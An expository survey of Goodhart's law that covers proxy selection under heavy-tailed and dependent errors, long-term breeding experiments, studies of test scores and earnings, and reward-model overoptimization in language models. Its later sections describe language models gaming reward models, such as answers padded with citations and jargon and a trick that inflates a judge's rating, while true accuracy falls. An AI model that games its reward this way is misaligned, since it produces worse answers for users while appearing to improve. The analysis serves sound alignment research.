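The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.89 across the whole pool. A selector who tests the proxy on 1,000 random options has a 90% chance of seeing no strange ones, and raising the cutoff from 3 to 4 would still look harmless. Raising it one step further takes the average true value of the selected options from well above the pool's average to well below it.

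Leo Gao, the first author of the reward-model paper that proved the shrinkage formula, commented that dependence seemed a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than heavy-tailed independent noise. Another reader objected to the idea of an error term. X is only a name for U − V, so the error depends on true value even when the proxy doesn't. In the normal formula, an irrelevant proxy has c = −a, which makes the slope zero. Setting c to zero is therefore a substantial assumption, because it means the proxy equals the true value plus something unrelated.

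Thomas and Kwa accept much of this. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states that true value and error will not be independent in real life, and Kwa has called the independence assumption probably the biggest weakness of the work. In replies to readers, they give a two-part defense.

They set out to study regressional Goodhart, and thought it more interesting to show that selection can fail even under independence than to show again that pursuing one goal can damage another. Kwa considers extremal failures, like that of the wind gauge, more important overall. They also think independence is a fair first approximation for some proxies. For example, some features of a research plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a known problem, while others raise it for no good reason, such as impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone. A feature that wins enormous undeserved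 approval, like a trick that gets the judge to type a huge number into the rating box, was probably selected for that effect and needn't affect quality much either way.

So the disagreement is about what options with enormous errors are like. If the strange options in the table had an average true value of 0 instead of −3, the hardest selection would end up no better than a random choice, which is the result Thomas and Kwa proved for independent heavy-tailed errors. An average below 0 makes it worse than random. Kwa has similarly written that when errors are heavy-tailed and dependent, expected value will depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high errors are. He doubts that an outcome people have overrated by trillions of points would be especially good.

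A model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which a reader of the essay pointed to, gives a reason to expect a worse-than-average outcome. In the model, people care about several features of the world, resources are limited, and improving one feature always means giving up some of another. An optimizer given only some of the features sacrifices all the others. The same reader found this result unsurprising, because the model rules out improvements that require no sacrifice, and real life has plenty of them. The model applies best when an optimizer has already used up those improvements, which is also when selection is strongest.

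### Plans that are easy to check

Dependence can also help the selector. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that very good plans may sometimes be easier to evaluate, because a computer can efficiently check a formal proof. It advises anyone who wants to generate plans with AI and select them by rating to have a reason to think that the errors are light-tailed, that training differs from selection in a helpful way, or that the dependence helps them.

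But in Kwa's counterexample, the best options are the easiest to evaluate. Their scores have no error, yet selection on the raw score still fails because mediocre options with large errors outscore them. With a thousand options, the top scorer has an expected true value of only about 0.4, compared with 3.24 for the best option available.

The selector benefits only if it knows which scores are reliable. A selector that could see which options had no error would ignore the rest, take the highest exact score and get the 3.24. Formal proofs make this possible because a checker rejects bad proofs as reliably as it accepts good ones, so a selector can require a proof and discard every plan without one, however persuasive. If the proof covers only part of what makes a plan good, someone still has to judge the rest, and a plan can still win by being overrated there.

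## How has long selection on noisy measures worked outside AI?

Farmers have selected on noisy measures for longer than anyone else. A few breeding experiments have run for decades, and they test the straight-line rule and show what happens to values that a proxy leaves out. The records for people are shorter, but large studies of test scores and earnings extend well into the top of the range, where the rule is most doubtful.

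### The breeder's equation

A breeder can weigh a chicken but can't see its breeding value, which is the performance to expect from its offspring. A heavy bird may have good genes, or it may have eaten well and escaped illness. Its weight is the proxy U, its breeding value is V, and everything else that affected its weight is the error X. Breeders who keep the heaviest birds as parents predict the next generation with the breeder's equation:

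response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the flock's average, and the response is how far their offspring's average lies above it. Heritability is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of the trait, so it is the same as the shrinkage factor. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) puts the heritability of body weight in chickens at about 25%. If the chosen parents average 200 grams above the flock, their chicks should average about 50 grams above it.

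The textbook chapter *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, from LibreTexts, derives the equation from Galton's regression of offspring on the average of their two parents. Galton's slope of two-thirds was in effect an estimate of the heritability of height, which Hill puts at about 80%. If the effects of genes simply add up, inheritance does not draw offspring back toward a type, as Galton believed it did. The chicks then pass the whole 50 grams on to their own offspring, and the breeder can select again from a higher starting point.

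The breeder's equation needs much the same conditions as the normal model. Houchmandzadeh's *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (2013) gives an example with two equal groups of animals whose average breeding values are 6 units apart. With normal noise added, the trait looks as though it follows a single bell curve, and its heritability is one-half. For an animal 20 units above average, or about four standard deviations, the equation predicts a breeding value 10 units above average, but the expected value is 7. The equation overestimates because nearly every animal at that level belongs to the better group, and most of the variation within a group is noise.

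Hill defends the equation mainly on practical grounds. When many genes each contribute a little, breeding values should be roughly normally distributed, and predictions that assume this have worked well for dairy cattle even though the underlying genetic model is far too simple.

### A century of corn

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started four strains from one variety of corn, selecting them for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. For most of the experiment, the breeders analyzed individual ears each generation and kept about one in five for seed. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that after more than a hundred generations, oil in the high-oil strain had risen from 4.7% of the kernel to 22.4%, protein in the high-protein strain had risen from 10.9% to 26.9%, and both were still rising.

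After 61 generations, the high-oil and low-oil corn strains differed by 34 times the original population's standard deviation. A single round of selection could not have produced that difference. If oil content were normally distributed, the highest and lowest of ten billion original ears would be only about 13 standard deviations apart. Repeated selection gets further because each generation reshuffles the genes of the chosen parents, producing combinations that the original population was too small to contain.

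Each round of selection was mild. The top fifth of a normal population averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the breeders never relied on the straight-line rule far into the tail. They also measured every generation afresh. An ear could be selected once because of a laboratory mistake, but its offspring had to score well without the mistake. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found the same protection when their simulated firms drew new luck every period. The corn experiment is therefore good evidence for repeated, moderate selection, but not for what happens when a selector takes the single highest score out of a billion.

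The direction of the response was much easier to predict than its size. In the first nine generations, the high-oil strain gained about half of the selection differential (the amount by which the chosen ears exceeded their generation's average), as a heritability of 0.50 would imply. By generations 59 to 88, that fraction had fallen to 0.08, yet oil content still rose by about 0.16 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.22 at the start. These figures imply that the selection differential grew from about 0.4 points to about 2. Ears in the high strains had become more variable, which made up for most of the fall in heritability.

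In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) forecast later results by extending the experiment's past trends, and at least 9 of 12 forecasts were seriously wrong. Forecasts for the high-oil strain became very accurate when they were based on the parts of the kernel that determine its oil content. Growing conditions also affected the gains. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, the high-protein strain's gains nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26 points per generation.

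The low strains stopped responding by about generation 76. Hill explains that the low-oil strain had almost no oil left to lose and that the low-protein strain had presumably reached the minimum a seed needs to survive. However good the proxy, the response to selection can't stay linear once a trait reaches a physical limit.

Selection for oil and protein also lowered the kernel's starch content. Between about generations 65 and 100, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6% in the high-oil strain and from 32.7% to 23.4% in the high-protein strain. Some decline was unavoidable because the components of a kernel must add up to 100%. The decline didn't matter for an experiment on oil and protein, but for a farmer who wanted starch, the crop would have got worse for decades while the proxy, oil or protein content, rose.

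### More milk, fewer calves

American dairy breeders made a similar trade without intending to. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Holstein cow's annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. By the end of that period, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Both changes were nearly linear.

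An experiment at the University of Minnesota showed that selection for milk, rather than changes in feed or management, caused both the rise in yield and the decline in fertility. From 1964 onward, the university kept one group of Holsteins without selection and selected another for milk, in the same conditions. Yield and fertility didn't change in the unselected cows, but both followed the national trend in the selected cows. Veterinary costs also rose in the selected cows, which Ma and colleagues suspect reflects weaker immunity.

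Remeasuring each generation protected the corn breeders from luck, but it did not protect dairy breeders from declining fertility. A cow passes on genes that raise milk yield and lower fertility just as reliably as genes that only raise milk yield. A breeder who measures only milk in each new generation will confirm that the gains are real but won't detect the drop in fertility.

If a farmer values both milk and fertility, whether the overall result is a gain or a loss depends on prices. The cows gave about 167 kg more milk a year for each day added to the time to conceive. That may be worthwhile for a farm that milks all year round. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* explains that on farms that depend on spring grass, most cows need to calve within about six weeks of one another. A delay of 30 days would use up most of that window, so a trait can decline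 at a steady rate while the losses from it accelerate.

Breeders had expected better management to compensate for any genetic decline in fertility, but it didn't. The US had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003. Pregnancy rates have been rising since about 2000, and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes the rise to better management, including scheduled insemination, and to the shift toward selecting for fertility and health.

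Breeders have also made meat chickens grow much faster. According to Hill, when researchers raised 1957 and 2001 strains on the same modern diet, the 1957 birds averaged 0.81 kg at eight weeks and the 2001 birds averaged 3.95 kg. Selection for growth had weakened the birds' legs and reduced their survival, but leg strength and survival improved once breeders selected for them too.

These repairs worked because cows that don't conceive and chickens that can't walk are easy to notice. But adding the missing trait to the target creates a new difficulty, which the geneticist Douglas Falconer pointed out in 1960 and *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age of Genomics* restates. Selection on several traits at once first uses up the genes that improve all of them. The remaining genes tend to improve one trait and worsen another, so the traits become more negatively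 correlated as selection continues. Long selection therefore tends to produce the situation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumed, in which the easy improvements have already been made.

### Do higher test scores still help at the top?

Under the normal model, an extra point on a test predicts the same average gain in the outcome at the top of the scale as in the middle. NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011) associates the writer Malcolm Gladwell with the rival "good enough" view, in which ability matters only up to a threshold and luck decides the rest.

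Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, looked for such a threshold in four large data sets. One linked the SAT scores of more than 150,000 students entering 110 colleges in 2006 to their first-year grades. Another linked more than 5,000 soldiers' scores on an army aptitude test to later ratings of how well they did their jobs. The other two compared tests taken in high school with college grades. In all four, people with higher scores performed better on average, all the way up the range. The relationship was usually steeper at the top than at the bottom.

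The extra steepness may come partly from admissions. A college that accepts a student with a low score has usually seen some other strength, which raises the student's grades and flattens the bottom of the curve. This selection wouldn't create a rise at the top, so the evidence against a threshold is fairly strong over the range of these tests.

A test can't distinguish among people who get the maximum score. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s, avoided this problem by giving the SAT to children of about 12. Very few of them reached the maximum, so the test could distinguish even among those in the top 1% for their age. When researchers followed up decades later, those in the top quarter of that 1% had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter.

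The outcomes in all these studies are themselves proxies. They are grades, job ratings and patents that institutions record, so a harmful side effect that nobody recorded would not appear. The pressure on the tests was also limited. Applicants can get coaching, but none of them searched through millions of ways to raise a score without learning anything. Colleges also considered other evidence, so we can't infer from these results how well the SAT would predict if colleges used nothing else.

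### Top earners in three countries

The best-known evidence that a true value can stop rising with a proxy at the top comes from Sweden, where cognitive ability plateaus among high earners and dips slightly in the top 1%. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared men's scores on the military's test, taken at 18 or 19, with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Here pay is the proxy for ability, the true value.

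Luck could produce this plateau without being heavy-tailed, since the Laplace errors in the earlier example also made expected true value level off at one standard deviation. Only about the top 11% of scores in that example lie on the nearly flat part of the curve, which is close to the Swedish pattern among high earners. A decline in the top 1% would require a heavier tail or something like the unequal noise in Denrell and Liu's model. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* connects that model to the Swedish result.

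Keuschnigg and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. They argue that rich families help their sons into the best-paid jobs, and that an early lucky break leads to further ones. But we can't tell the cause from the shape of the curve, because the same plateau would appear if many of the ablest men chose research or public service over higher pay. In that case, the error would depend on true value.

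A comparison of Finland and Sweden raises a more basic doubt, because the two countries' curves look remarkably similar up to the top tenth of earners and diverge only there. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), the reply that found the relationship getting steeper near the top, used data on Finnish conscripts, with 336,000 men in the most restricted sample. On average, Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings were at the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th. A jointly normal model with a correlation of 0.43 gives 60, 66 and 80, so heavy-tailed luck isn't needed to explain the top of the Finnish curve. The model fits less well in the lower part of the earnings range, where the Finnish curve is nearly flat.

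Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country, and found very similar patterns in the two. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), men in the top 1% of earnings averaged one standard deviation above median earners in ability, and almost none of them had the lowest test scores. The highest earners are therefore about equally able in all three countries, but the results differ on whether they are abler than the men just below them.

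Nobody has explained the difference. The Swedish test's nine-point scale may be the cause, since its highest score is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average, according to the figures in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023). But Finland also used a nine-point scale, and Terviö got nearly the same curve from much finer scores. He suggests that the countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. The Finnish data also replace every wage in the top 1% with that group's median, so they couldn't show a decline within that group.

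Heavy-tailed luck could therefore still explain the Swedish plateau, but it isn't a general fact about high pay. Even the plateau wouldn't prove that top earners owe their extra pay to luck, because treating cognitive ability as the true value means counting every other useful quality as error. The Finnish military also tests conscripts' personalities, scoring traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Those scores have a correlation of only 0.41 with cognitive ability, and they too rise with earnings all the way to the top of the range.

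## Do reward models for language models behave as the normal model predicts?

A computer can draw 60,000 answers from a language model, score them all and keep the best, whereas no employer ranks that many applicants for one job. Researchers can therefore use language models to test the straight-line rule much further into the tail than they can with breeding or hiring records.

Developers want a language model to give answers that people would find helpful and accurate, but they can't pay people to check every one. So they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model can then score any answer. Its score is the proxy U, and the judgment a careful person would reach is the true value V.

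Developers mostly select on the score in two ways. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the job test. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself over many rounds so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Best-of-n is simpler, and it can work better. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, keeping the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, and that human judges found the answers noticeably better even with the best of four.

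Measuring V at this scale would take a huge number of human judgments, so researchers often use the score of one large reward model, called the gold reward, in place of V. They label comparisons with the large model, train smaller reward models on those labels, select answers with the smaller models, and score the selected answers with the large one. Experiments done this way don't reveal the large model's own mistakes about what people want.

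### Measuring selection pressure in nats

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a common measure of selection pressure, and researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, let P be the probability that the optimized model gives it and Q the probability that the original model gives it. Then

K = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

where the sum runs over all answers. K is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. If a selector accepts only the top 1% of answers, each accepted answer becomes 100 times as likely as before, so K is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to ln n − 1 for large n.

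The normal model predicts how much true value can be gained for a given K. Suppose the original model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_U. The largest increase in average score for a given K comes from multiplying each answer's probability by e^(λU) and rescaling, where λ sets the strength of selection. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It shifts the bell curve upward without changing its shape, and a shift of s uses s²/(2σ_U²) nats, so K nats raise the average score by σ_U√(2K). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy can do better for the same K when rewards are normally distributed.

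Tilting depends only on the score, so at any given score the average true value stays where it was, on the regression line. The slope of that line is rσ_V/σ_U, where σ_V is the standard deviation of true value. Multiplying the two gives the prediction:

gain in true value = r × σ_V × √(2K)

Under the normal model, the gain never declines as the divergence K increases. Quadrupling K doubles the gain, so a graph of true value against √K should be a straight line.

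| Candidates | K in nats | Highest possible average score, √(2K) | Average score of the best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06 | 4.86 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the average. Best-of-n comes close to the limit at every size, so the square-root formula should describe it well.

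### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to write the answers. These models are from the GPT-3 generation and are much smaller than current ones.

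Gold reward rose at first and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Writing d for √K and setting the original model's gold reward to zero, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Under the normal model, the best-of-n curve would have only its first term, αd. The second term bends the curve down. By the formula, gold reward that peaked at 5 nats, or about 400 candidates, would return to its starting level at 20 nats, or more than a billion candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

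One of their examples shows how a small proxy goes wrong. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. Out of a hundred, the top answer was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold reward of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is imperfect too. Averages over many questions follow a much smoother trend.

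Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards and a smaller β, so the curve bent down more gently. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in gold reward. It can change a model in ways that increase K without affecting any score, so K is a good measure of pressure only within a single method. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty proportional to K from the reward, a common way of keeping the model close to its starting point. The penalty did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. OpenAI put the start of the decline at around 10 nats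 in the reinforcement learning it had studied by then, which included summarizing text.

### Why regression alone can't explain the fall

If regression were the only problem, the shrinkage formula would apply and gold reward would have to rise whenever proxy reward did. Gold reward fell while proxy reward rose, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the error violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

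In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the average true value of the best of n never falls as n grows if the error is independent of the true value and its density has a concave logarithm, as normal and Laplace errors do. This holds for any distribution of true values with upper and lower limits. A decline therefore needs either heavier-tailed error or error that depends on the true value.

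Gao and colleagues suspected the second kind of cause, in the form of extremal Goodhart. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The model may learn to reward length, and heavy selection will then produce answers far longer than any in those comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They attributed β mostly to failures like this, and thought it was smaller for larger proxies because those are more robust.

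They still interpreted the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. This reading is based on the normal model, in which proxy reward and gold reward both rise in proportion to √K and, if the error is independent, the ratio of their slopes is the shrinkage factor.

This reading is plausible but imprecise. The proxy curves bent slightly, and straight lines fitted them poorly. Gao and colleagues also expected causal Goodhart to look the same as regression in their data, for example when informative answers happen to be long and the reward model learns to favor length. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at K = 1, not a slope. One value of α fitted proxies of every size, whereas the normal model predicts a faster rise for proxies that correlate better with gold reward.

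### A divergence penalty only works if errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues examined the other possible cause, heavy-tailed error. Besides their theorems about selection above a cutoff, they proved several about training with a limit or penalty on K. Developers hope that a small K keeps the model's answers familiar enough for the reward model to remain accurate.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, a model can reach a very large average reward while K stays close to zero. Suppose rewards follow the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. If a model gives its usual answers 99% of the time and an answer scoring above 1,000 the other 1%, its average reward rises by about 15, and K is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises just as much, and K is only 0.0003 nats. With normal rewards of the same variance, a rise of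 15 would require a K of 37.5 nats.

True value hardly changes in these examples because the model almost always gives its usual answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, its average must approach the original average as K approaches zero. A small K therefore limits how much harm the model can do, but it also allows a huge proxy reward with no improvement in true value. They don't claim that training must produce such a model. With an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, in which case true value might grow too.

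Under the favorable theorem, if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty on K. Exponential tilting shows why. Since U = V + X, the weight e^(λU) equals e^(λV) × e^(λX). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V has exactly the distribution it would have if the selector had tilted on true value directly with the same λ.

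Exponential tails are again an exception. With standard normal true value and Laplace error of scale 1, tilting works only for λ below 1, because the average reward grows without bound as λ approaches 1. Expected true value stays below 1 however large K gets, the same plateau as under threshold selection.

Changing the penalty can also help. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. They prove that limiting this divergence caps the rise in reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws like the Student-t. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty also kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

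### Were the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues measured how rewards were distributed in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model, which is a more realistic test. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the text written by a language model. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random text was ambiguous. A direct search for inputs with unusually high rewards found none extreme enough to produce catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

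These are distributions of U, while the theorems are about X. But V and X could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed only if they cancelled out almost exactly at the extremes, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly have shown a tail as heavy as the Student-t one above, though it could easily have missed a strange kind of answer that turns up once in 100,000 draws.

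If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, true value should have kept rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the error and true value were probably dependent. Answers that earn a large undeserved reward may have features that people dislike, so selecting for error also selects for low true value. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones didn't.

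One way to tell these explanations apart is to compare answers chosen for a high reward with random ones. If the chosen answers are worse on average, the error must depend on the true value, because selection with independent error does no worse on average than random choice.

### How much data a proxy needs

The amount of pressure a reward model can take should depend on how much it has learned, but Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question, and people have made M comparisons. The gain over an unselected answer then can't exceed

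σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the braces is the square-root limit for a perfect proxy. The second comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about the rest, so on average, a selector can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal values averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

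A selector can achieve a gain of at least about 70% of this limit when K and M are large. People compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, and the selector ranks the answers by how many comparisons each one won. If people's choices are noisy, the noise averages out as the set grows. Training a language model on preferences then becomes equivalent to a much simpler problem, picking the largest of many independent normal values using noisy comparisons.

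In this theory, the gain levels off once K exceeds roughly ln(pM) but doesn't fall. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct is the expected true value given all the comparisons, so it already includes the kind of correction that protects against the optimizer's curse. A neural network trained on the same comparisons may produce worse estimates, and the theorem doesn't rule out harm from selecting heavily on those.

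The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy was trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then tested on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers apiece. The result recorded for each proxy was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

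These peaks rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). When the labels followed gold reward without noise, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peaks for every proxy size. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking, it accounted for 95 to 96%. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

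The √(ln M) formula fits well, but the evidence for it over a formula based on ln M is mixed. For the smallest proxy without noise, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation and ln M for 99.0%, and with noise ln M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when labels were noiseless. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse in every case, so the steeply diminishing returns from data are much better established than their exact form.

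Aouad and colleagues found that the normal model predicts the best achievable gain surprisingly well, even though gold rewards weren't quite normal and, in the four questions they examined, were skewed toward bad answers. Because they analyzed only the highest point of each curve, their results don't show whether gold reward levels off or falls at larger n.

### Declines with other kinds of reward

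Measures other than gold reward also fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries of online posts with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as K increased, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) began to get worse almost immediately. One method showed little or no decline in the largest model (6.9 billion).

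Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist that another model uses to grade each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and tested on a separate benchmark. Its benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its training reward kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

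*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even larger loss in a model trained on legal questions. Training raised the proxy reward but cut accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling when the logged divergence was 0.007 nats. A change that small in the distribution of whole answers could shift accuracy by at most about six points, so the logged figure is probably an average per word fragment and not comparable with the K used above.

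### When the answers can be checked

We can measure true value more reliably in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. True value is then 1 or 0, so it can't keep growing with √K, but it should still never fall as n rises.

Other outcomes are possible in theory. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which selecting on an imperfect proxy can help steadily, help and then harm, harm from the start, or harm and then help. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives the same four patterns from the fact that best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

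Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. With few candidates, the averages decide the contest, and right answers usually have the higher average. With many candidates, the spreads decide it. If wrong answers vary more, the best of them eventually overtakes the best right answer, and the success rate falls toward zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens at around

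n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point comes at about 260 candidates if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2, so a small difference in spread determines whether anyone sees the decline.

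Six highly rated reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Success rates mostly rose more slowly than with a perfect checker, and in some settings they leveled off or fell. Selection fails because the spread of the error depends on the true value, as it did when only middling options were noisy.

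Gui and colleagues give a better idea of how common the problem is. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming, with 32 answers to each question. The top eighth of answers by score were right less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, all involving programming.

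With one reward model, the success rate on programming peaked at the best of two answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at the best of 32. With three others, any selection lowered the success rate. Keeping the best of 32 lowered it by about 17 points for two of them and 8 points for the third, which had 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the decline. These three results fall below the floor, so heavy tails alone can't explain them. One of the three is a Starling model of the same size as the one whose rewards Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normal on ordinary text. That supports their suspicion that dependence matters more than heavy tails, at least for code.

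The other four sets of tasks showed no such failures, but 32 answers amount to only 2.5 nats of pressure. Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, or 4.5 nats, and found no reliable decline when the models saw both question and answer in the usual format. The earlier experiments often applied more pressure, which gave gold reward more opportunity to fall. Where selection did fail, limiting n reduced the damage. Gui and colleagues chose a maximum n using half the questions and applied it to the other half, which raised the success rate in the six failing combinations by about 9 points compared with always taking the best of 32.

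Automatic checkers make mistakes too. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how models learn mathematical reasoning from their own answers, human experts re-examined answers that a checker had accepted. The more attempts a model had needed to get an answer accepted, the more often the experts found it to be wrong.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99% of its accepted answers are right, but if it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% are. Needing hundreds of attempts is evidence that the problem is hard for the model, and on hard problems most accepted answers are wrong ones that the checker failed to reject.

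## Does any of this show that losses from optimizing a proxy are bounded?

It is tempting to turn the straight-line result into a general argument that covers powerful AI systems as well as job tests. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The proxy is positively correlated with what we want.
2. The two are jointly normal, or near enough.
3. Each further point of proxy score therefore brings the same further amount of true value, on average.
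4. Optimizing a proxy amounts to picking high scorers from a fixed pool of options.
5. Strong optimization is therefore inefficient but not ruinous.

Hardly anyone argues this as their own view. The clearest statement is in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, where Drake Thomas recalls once believing that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough would fail, then encountering an objection, which Thomas summarizes as "The proxy is inefficient, but it's not doomed". Thomas credits Eric Neyman in a footnote with making the point clear, but goes on to call the story "a little too rosy". Neyman's 2023 essay, *How much do you believe your results?*, uses the same ellipse and a line of slope one-half to decide how far to discount the results of trials, and makes no claim about AI.

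Heavy-tailed or dependent errors break the second premise. The fourth can also fail, because a powerful optimizer can build new options instead of only choosing from a pool. Some of these may be so unlike anything in the pool that the correlation in the first premise gives no information about them.

### Two bounds that hold

If every option's score is within some small amount ε of its true value, the highest-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This holds however many options the optimizer searches, and it needs no further assumption about distributions. The best option scores at least its true value minus ε, and the winner scores at least as much as that. The winner's true value is at most ε below its own score, so it is at most 2ε below the best option's true value.

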